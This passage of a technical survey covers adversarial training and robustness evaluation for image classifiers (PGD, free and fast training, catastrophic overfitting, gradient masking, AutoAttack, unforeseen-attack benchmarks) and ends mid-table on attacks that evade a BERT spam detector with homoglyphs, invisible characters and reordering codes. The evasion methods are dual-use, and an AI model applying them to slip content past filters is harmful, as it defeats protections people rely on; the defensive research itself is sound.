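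They acknowledge that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist. The study's chance of finding one depends on the fraction of the ball from which gradient steps lead to it. If that region fills one ten-thousandth of the ball, 100,000 random starts will almost certainly hit it. If it fills one millionth, they will miss it about nine times in ten. Regions that small need not be narrow in high dimensions. A box that spans 99% of the ball's width in each of 3,072 directions fills only about four parts in a hundred trillion of its volume. The study is therefore good evidence about what random restarts find on ten images, but weaker evidence about whether higher maxima exist.

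### Restarts in evaluation and in training

Mądry and colleagues restart the search when they evaluate a network but not within a training batch. During evaluation, the network is fixed and a single successful attack counts as a failure of the defence, so extra starts can only lower the measured accuracy. During training, each example gets a new random start in every epoch (a full pass through the training data), so the search uses many starts over many epochs, although the parameters change in between. Five restarts in every batch would multiply the computation needed for the search by five.

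Their 2017 MNIST results show the effect of a longer evaluation. The network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM.

| Steps | Starts | Gradient computations per image | Robust accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Restarts alone exposed errors on another 2.8% of the images. This is compatible with closely clustered losses, because a small difference in loss can determine whether an image near a class boundary is misclassified.

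The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Training also used the seven-step search, which overstated the accuracy under 20 steps by more than four points. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues is far more robust at the same budget.

### Free training

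Each of the K steps adds a gradient computation, so the search accounts for most of the computation in training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD. Earlier teams had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

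Shafahi and colleagues observed that the backward pass for the parameters can also supply the gradient for the input with almost no extra computation. In their "free" training, each pass updates θ to lower the loss and δ to raise it. One pass gives δ only one step, so they repeat each batch m times in a row and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total work the same. The search on each new batch starts from the δ left over from the previous batch.

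With m = 8, training took 785 minutes. The network reached 86.0% accuracy on clean inputs and 46.3% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for seven-step training. With m = 2, clean accuracy rose to 91.5% but robust accuracy fell to 33.4%. Each δ is also slightly out of date, because the parameters change at the same time. This did little harm here, probably because one update barely changes the network.

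*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) explains that another scheme, YOPO, avoids most full backward passes in the search by using an approximation based on the network's first layer. On the same type of network, Shafahi and colleagues measured 48.03% for free training, compared with a published 47.98% for YOPO.

### Fast training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its searches did not begin at δ = 0. They went back to one-step training and changed only the start and the step size. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

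| Start of the one-step search | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Change from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Each run took about 12 minutes. This "fast" training needs two gradient computations per example, one for the step and one for the parameters.

Wong and colleagues' claim that their one-step method is as effective as PGD training holds only against the older published figure of 45.8% robust accuracy. Seven-step PGD reached 50.69% in 69 minutes when they trained it with the same faster schedule and low-precision arithmetic. These general speed-ups account for most of the time saved over the original 80 hours of PGD training. Switching to the one-step search then made training nearly six times faster but lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

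### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. One-step training works at first, but then robustness to multi-step attacks collapses, often within a single epoch. The network still resists the one-step attack used in training, so the collapse does not show in the training loss.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. In one epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. After the collapse, even a three-step attack was misleading, because accuracy under it rose to 86%.

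The small example suggests how this can happen. FGSM jumped from 0 to 1, over the peak at 0.5, so training on its result would not lower that peak. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern when they varied the length of the FGSM step at test time on a collapsed network they had trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, so the network was making errors on images much closer to the original than those it had trained on.

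A developer can detect the collapse by running a multi-step attack on held-out images after each epoch. One-step accuracy above clean accuracy is another sign, since an attack should not make images easier to classify. To catch the problem earlier, Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradients at the start and end of the one-step search, which training already computes. These gradients point in similar directions when the loss is nearly linear, and their agreement began to fall about 50 batches before one-step and multi-step accuracy visibly separated. Pan found that the agreement between the directions of the one-step attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

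### Why random starts help

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argue in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a random start helps by making the change to the input shorter, and that the added variety in training examples is not crucial. Without a random start, FGSM always moves to a corner of the ball. From a uniform random start, a step of 8/255 with clipping often stops short of the surface, and the typical change has about 82% of the full length. The gradient measured at the start is more accurate over this shorter distance. This explanation also fits the failure at 16/255, because a step of twice the budget reaches a corner from any start. A result in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also supports it, since plain FGSM with a step of only 4/255 did not collapse.

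Random starts are no longer enough for one-step training at larger budgets. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.2% robust accuracy for one-step training with random starts and 30.7% for ten-step PGD. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes differences in direction between input gradients at different points of the set, which keeps the loss closer to linear but requires extra computation.

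SORA, a method by Teymourian and colleagues, puts more emphasis on variety and adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. It divides the slope at the end of the previous step by the slope at its beginning and keeps a running average of this ratio. If the average is near 1, the loss is almost linear and the method allows steps of up to 16/255. If the average is 0, the loss has levelled off and the limit is about 5/255. The method then changes each colour value by a random amount between zero and the limit.

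In their own experiments, the adaptive step size mattered more than the random sampling of steps. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the full method was 45.6% accurate under ten-step PGD, compared with 45.4% without the random sampling and 17.2% without the adaptive step size. Some earlier fixes also carried over poorly to PathMNIST. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, two methods that do well on CIFAR-10 scored 1.9% each on PathMNIST, while SORA scored 35.5%.

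### Resetting the parameters

Pan traces the collapse to the parameters and proposes a different remedy. Many training procedures keep a running average of recent parameter values. While plain FGSM training collapsed, the model with these averaged parameters stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent does almost nothing to reverse the drift toward the collapsed parameters.

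The proposed guard checks accuracy under ten-step PGD after each epoch and resets the parameters to their average if accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. Pan combined it with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the guard, and none of four collapsed with it. Mean accuracy with the guard was 50.45% under AutoAttack.

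With only four runs, Pan calculates, the collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The guard also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. In another run, accuracy collapsed on the test images but stayed high on the held-out images, so no check of this kind would have detected the collapse.

Other explanations concern what the collapsed network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step change to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. Both are compatible with Pan's explanation, which describes how the parameters reach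 the collapsed state.

### How close cheap training now comes

Comparisons between fast methods were unreliable for years because researchers used different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, fixed both for more than twenty methods and ruled out extra training data. Pan's later paper sets its own results beside theirs, all under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
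|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM training | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| Fast training (random start) | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| Free training | 44.3% | 21.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| Pan's guarded method | 50.5% | 27.2% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged parameters | 50.5% | 26.9% |

Plain FGSM training scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy under PGD, usually one from before the collapse. Averaging the parameters raised the score of PGD training by six points on CIFAR-10, more than any change to the inner search that Gowal and colleagues tried. The best one-step method now matches multi-step training on these small networks in about half the time, 1.05 hours against two. This result may not hold for larger networks or budgets, where one-step searches have the most trouble.

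Some researchers reduce the number of searches instead. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) questions the assumption that all training examples contribute equally to robustness, and saves computation by running the full search on only some of them. Haldar and Song replace the search with a second network that takes an example and outputs a change. They prove that a large enough network can approximate the ideal attack under certain smoothness conditions, but this does not guarantee that training will find such a network. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier generator networks of this kind were hard to scale to ImageNet.

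Searches can also share information across examples. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that when the attacker's objective penalizes the distance moved, separate searches can move examples farther than necessary. Two examples may each climb to a point that is closer to the other's starting point. Swapping the end points leaves the total loss unchanged and lowers the total distance penalty, so their method alternates between climbing and reassigning end points within a batch. This benefit disappears when the attacker is limited to an ordinary ball, because distance within the ball is not penalized.

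### Discrete inputs

When the attacker swaps words or edits code, the search has to choose among separate options instead of taking gradient steps. If each word of a 20-word sentence has ten permitted substitutes, there are 11²⁰ possible versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Attacks usually search greedily. TextFooler, the synonym attack of Jin and colleagues, removes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence drops, then replaces the most influential words one at a time until the label changes. This takes a few hundred queries at most for such a sentence, but it can miss a pair of swaps that works only in combination. Gradients can still help rank the candidate swaps by estimating how much each would raise the loss.

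*InfoCL* (2023), which trains text classifiers on a sequence of tasks, saves computation in a similar way to free training. It takes several gradient steps to adjust a small change to the word embeddings, adds up the parameter gradients from all the steps, and updates the parameters once.

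## Checking whether the search was strong enough

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail because it searched poorly. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Suppose a network withstands PGD on 600 of 1,000 test images but would withstand a perfect search on only 450. The developer would report a robust accuracy of 60% when the true figure is 45%. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the score alone is not enough to tell which.

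Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. For each image, the developer tries to prove that no member of S(x) changes the label, and the bound is the share of images with a proof. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) discusses an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Croce and Hein's attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The gap is usually wider because exact proofs are often impractical for large networks and faster methods prove fewer images robust. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large changes were allowed. A certificate, like an attack, also needs a stated set,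 so the MNIST proof does not cover rotated digits.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when they give the attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. Rounding alone can cause this. Suppose a two-class network scores the true class 5 points above the other, which gives the true class a probability p of about 0.993. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − p, which is small but usable. If the developer multiplies all scores by 10, the gap becomes 50 and 1 − p falls to about 2 × 10⁻²². In 32-bit arithmetic, p then rounds to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD stays where it started. The network is no more robust, because it still gives every input the same label as before.

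Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made PGD work much better against it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs of masking:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | The longer search should do at least as well, so it is probably stuck |
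| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Accuracy stays high at an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random sampling finds errors that gradient steps miss | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger budget does not help the attacker | The larger set contains the smaller one |

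An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough for the unlimited-budget test when pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give all these images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. A measured accuracy of 40% at that budget would prove that the search had failed.

Passing all five tests does not prove that the search succeeded. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that some masked networks show none of the signs, and object that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

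### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs against a particular defence. For example, a defence might round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues keep the rounding when they compute the network's output, but compute the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but following it for many steps still leads to adversarial examples.

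If a defence randomly resizes the image, a single gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If a defence runs the image through a long repeated computation, the gradient can shrink to nearly zero or become extremely large. The attacker then rewrites the input using new variables that let the search skip the repeated computation.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke one of these partly and six completely, reducing the accuracy of the six to between 0% and 9%. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues found no masking in the version by Mądry and colleagues. That result is a large part of why adversarial training became the standard defence.

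It is hard to know when an adaptive evaluation is finished. In 2020, researchers broke several defences whose designers had already tried to attack them adaptively. Adaptive attacks also take a lot of work, and scores are hard to compare because the attacks differ from one defence to the next. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, therefore uses a fixed set of attacks, restricts which kinds of network may enter, and accepts adaptive results as a supplement.

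### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein designed to run without tuning. It runs all four within the same perturbation ball and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which begins with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. This finds errors that a fixed step size misses.

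The second attack runs Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to deal with the scaling problem. In its basic form, this loss divides the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the first- and third-highest scores, and negates the result. If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 4, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4), or −1/3. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack uses a version that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 network, targeting specific classes lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%.

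The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, and it often still works when the usual loss gives poor gradients. The last, the black-box Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. Gradient masking does not stop it because it uses no gradients.

One attack is not enough, as Croce and Hein's results show for five CIFAR-10 networks from teams led by Mądry, Atzmon, Pang, Chan and Xiao. The attack budget is about 8/255 for every network, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

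| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a percentage point of each other, and the black-box attack was weaker, as expected. On Xiao's network, FAB never succeeded and the black-box attack was the strongest, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

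For 48 of 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. *Auto-ART* (2026) overstates this by putting the drop above ten points in most cases. For the remaining network, the original team had run PGD with 180 restarts, and the two results differed by only 0.03 points.

One of the largest drops, from 66.9% to 26.9%, was for a network trained with Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training. Their finding that training with two search steps works almost as well as with seven relies on a 100-step PGD attack, so it deserves less confidence than the one-point difference suggests. Other adversarially trained networks need checking too, since *Auto-ART* notes that TRADES, a popular variant with separate loss terms for clean accuracy and robustness, masks gradients under some settings.

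Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It searches only for perturbations within ℓp balls, so a high score is not evidence of robustness to warps or fog.

### Robust overfitting

Training for too long can produce a poor network even when the search is strong. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images fell throughout. On ImageNet at 4/255, continued training lowered robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

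Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The network fits the attacked versions of its training images in a way that does not carry over to new images. The search still works, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, where a one-step search stops finding the errors.

The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the parameters from the best point in training. The developer can't choose that point from the training loss or from clean accuracy, which doesn't measure robustness, so they have to choose it by attacking images held out from training. Rice and colleagues attacked 1,000 held-out images with PGD. The checkpoint they chose this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint in hindsight.

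Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress at the time. With it, plain PGD training reached 56.8% accuracy under attack, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES. Penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images, used on their own, did no better than early stopping. More data did help, and when *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 20 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training.

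When the developer does not know S(x), the validation attack is a guess. Suppose one checkpoint is 57% accurate under ℓ∞ changes and 30% under warping, while a later one is 49% and 36% accurate. Validation with ℓ∞ PGD selects the first, which is the wrong choice if the attacker warps images. Adding a warping attack to the validation would fix this case, but only because the developer had thought of warping. Every other setting that a developer tunes on attacked images, such as the training budget, depends on the same guess.

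### The best results on RobustBench

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. These were the leading entries in July 2026, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
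| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters and the 82-layer version has 316 million, so the 94-layer version should have about 365 million. Swin-L has about 200 million. These networks are large for the task, especially on CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels wide.

All three entries date from 2024 and use MeanSparse, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MeanSparse*. The method takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their averages. This raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. Suppressing these variations can also flatten the gradient, so an adaptive attack aimed at this operation would test the gains of about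 two points better than AutoAttack alone.

Robustness still lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel puts the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, 5.9 and 12.2 points above that of the most robust entries.

Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap to perfect robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from network size and the number and quality of artificial training images. Predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which is about the team's estimate of human performance on attacked images. Training their best network took just over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, but reaching 90% with current methods would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024.

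### Measuring the whole curve

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image, and the sizes of these changes give the robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes found for five images are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 14 brightness levels, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 6 and 40% at a budget of 8.

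Scionis and colleagues combine several attacks of this kind and keep the smallest change that any of them finds. They count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, and give more queries to the attacks that contribute most. They chose the allocation on 17 networks and tested it on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each.

With 12,000 queries per image, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budgets on all 13 test networks, and measured accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack. For ℓ1, it matched or beat AutoAttack on ten networks, and accuracy was 0.6 points lower on average. For ℓ∞, it did so on only five, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The usual ℓ∞ scores therefore appear close to the lowest accuracy current attacks can reach, whereas AutoAttack's ℓ2 scores were somewhat too high.

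The curves help a defender who is unsure of the attacker's budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. A developer who picks the top network at a budget of 0.5 may therefore be picking the wrong one for an attacker who uses 1.0. However, the ensemble contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it cannot replace Square Attack as a check for gradient masking.

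### Weak search or wrong set

Results for a network from Gowal and colleagues show the difference between the two problems. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 66.5% under AutoAttack and 66.7% under the minimum-norm ensemble. This agreement suggests that the search was strong enough but does not establish it, because both attacks use versions of Auto-PGD and could miss the same errors. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, the same network's accuracy was 9.1% under AutoAttack and 7.8% under the ensemble. That budget lets an attacker switch 12 colour values from zero to full brightness, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow.

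A developer can check for both problems in this order:

1. Keep S(x) fixed and give PGD more steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
2. Run AutoAttack, or for other kinds of set, at least one attack that uses no gradients. A large further drop means that PGD was too weak.
3. Raise the budget until the attacker can erase the image. If accuracy stays above chance, the search is broken.
4. If the defence includes rounding, randomness or any other unusual operation, write an adaptive attack against it.
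5. Once these results agree, attack the network with a different type of manipulation, and test whether each input that fools it belongs to S(x). An input inside S(x) is one that the earlier search missed, so the search needs work. If the input lies outside S(x) and people still give it the original label, the set was too narrow, and a stronger search of the same set would not have found it.

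## How much robustness is lost against manipulations not trained on

A classifier that is more robust than another under one manipulation set can be less robust under a different set. This can happen even with two linear classifiers. The one-input classifier has weights w = (1, 0), so it ignores the second input value. The two-input classifier has weights w = (1, 1), so it adds the two values. Both correctly label the input x = (1, 0.6) as +1, with margins of 1 and 1.6 respectively.

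As before, an ℓ∞ budget ε lets the attacker lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best to spend everything on the value with the largest weight, which lowers the margin by ε times that weight. Dividing the margin by the sum, or by the largest weight, gives the smallest budget that causes an error:

| Classifier | Margin | Smallest ℓ∞ budget | Smallest ℓ1 budget |
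|---|---|---|---|
| One-input, w = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| Two-input, w = (1, 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 | 1.6 / 1 = 1.6 |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.9 defeats only the two-input classifier, while an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 1.2 defeats only the one-input classifier. The second input gives the ℓ∞ attacker another value to shift, but it also reduces the damage from a change concentrated on one value. Which classifier is better therefore depends on the set of manipulations the developer assumed.

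### The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues built the benchmark ImageNet-UA to measure this loss on photographs. They trained 48 ResNet-50 networks, a standard mid-sized design, on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. They trained each network against one of eight attacks at one of several budgets. Six of the eight attacks count as unforeseen for a network trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes: ℓ1 changes, warping, fog, snow, JPEG and Gabor. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store a picture, and Gabor covers the picture with striped noise.

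The attacker runs a 200-step search, compared with 10 steps in training (30 for warping), to make the classifier assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class. Fog or snow with random settings had little effect on the classifiers, but snow optimised by the search caused more errors than random snow, even though it was lighter.

Attacks differ in strength, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each network with specialists. For an attack A at strength ε, ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that any ResNet-50 reached after adversarial training against A itself. The score of a network against A adds up its accuracy at six strengths and divides by the specialists' total:

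UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Suppose specialists keep 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30% accuracy under six strengths of fog, a total of 330. A network trained on something else keeps 60, 45, 30, 18, 9 and 3%, a total of 165. That is half as much, so its UAR for fog is 50. The six strengths come from a range that starts where a specialist loses almost no accuracy and ends where its accuracy drops below 25% or the images begin to confuse people. The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six unforeseen attacks.

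These are the results for networks trained on ℓ∞ changes, with the budget in brightness levels out of 255, and for the best network trained on ℓ2 changes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
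| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training carries over to some extent to manipulations not trained on. Training with even the smallest ℓ∞ budget more than doubled the score against unforeseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. But models trained against a specific attack scored above 80 against that attack, and often above 90, far higher than the best score of 50.7 against unforeseen attacks.

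Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4 to 16 increased the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the unforeseen-attack score from 42.3 to 37.5. Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to training at large budgets, which they say fits the network to ℓ∞ changes at the expense of everything else. Clean accuracy fell too, but the ℓ2 results count against the simpler explanation that these networks are worse at classifying any image. A network trained at twice the ℓ2 budget in the table had a clean accuracy of only 68.3%, lower than any ℓ∞ network, and still scored 50.5 on unforeseen attacks.

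The ℓ2 ball also allows more varied changes than the ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ2 budget of 2,400 lets the attacker change all of an image's roughly 150,000 colour values by about six levels, or switch 88 of them from zero to full brightness. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 16, no value may change by more than 16 levels, so the network never trains on large changes to a few values.

### The later version

Kaufmann and colleagues moved the benchmark to the full ImageNet dataset with its 1,000 classes. They wrote 18 new attacks, adapted the existing warping attack, and chose eight of the 19 for the main test: JPEG, warping, wood, glitch, kaleidoscope, pixel, snow and Gabor. Wood overlays rings like those in timber, kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, and pixel makes the picture blocky. Developers may use the other 11 attacks for tuning. The new score, UA2, is plain accuracy averaged over the eight attacks at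 a medium strength:

UA2 = [Acc(A₁, ε₁) + … + Acc(A₈, ε₈)] / 8

Unlike mUAR, UA2 does not divide a network's accuracy by that of specialists trained against each attack, so a UA2 of 14% and an mUAR of 50 are not on the same scale. The last column gives each network's lowest accuracy under any single attack.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
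| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% (kaleidoscope) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 14.2% (snow) |

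Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest figure in a row. An attacker who can choose among the eight attacks therefore leaves the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 with at most 0.3% accuracy, although its average is 13.9%.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, as Kang and colleagues did in 2019. In the later results, its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.4% and the ℓ2-trained one 10.2%. ℓ2 training probably helps against JPEG because JPEG's conversion roughly preserves Euclidean length, so an attack on the stored numbers resembles an ℓ2 attack on the pixels. JPEG and ℓ1 attacks each made up a sixth of the 2019 score, so the advantage of ℓ2 training there may also come partly from these two attacks.

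In the later version, the score rose with the ℓ∞ training budget. ResNet-50s trained at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 scored 6.4%, 7.9% and 10.0%, and on CIFAR-10 the score rose from 37.3% at 4/255 to 41.4% at 8/255. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, where the score was flat between 4 and 8 levels and fell only at 16, a budget that the later ImageNet comparison does not include. It is not known whether the decline would appear on the newer attacks.

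DINOv2, the best network on the benchmark, had no adversarial training. It is a large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 reduces its accuracy to 15.3%, far below that of the adversarially trained ViT-base, yet it does slightly better on average against the eight unforeseen attacks. DINOv2 is much more accurate than ViT-base under kaleidoscope (46.2% versus 8.1%) but much less accurate under JPEG (14.3% versus 52.6%). Robustness to ℓp changes and robustness to unforeseen attacks are correlated across the networks that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, but a developer can't infer one from the other.

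### Text and software

Work from 2026 on text messages, programs and search engines found the same unevenness. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT language model to detect spam and attacked it in nine ways. Six are visible edits to words common in spam, such as adding a space or deleting a letter. The other three exploit how computers encode text, by inserting invisible characters, adding control codes that reorder the text, or using homoglyphs, which are letters from another alphabet that look the same, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a".

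The researchers then retrained the model on only two of the nine, inserted letters and invisible characters, and compared it with a model retrained on all nine. The table gives the share of altered spam that each model still caught:

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
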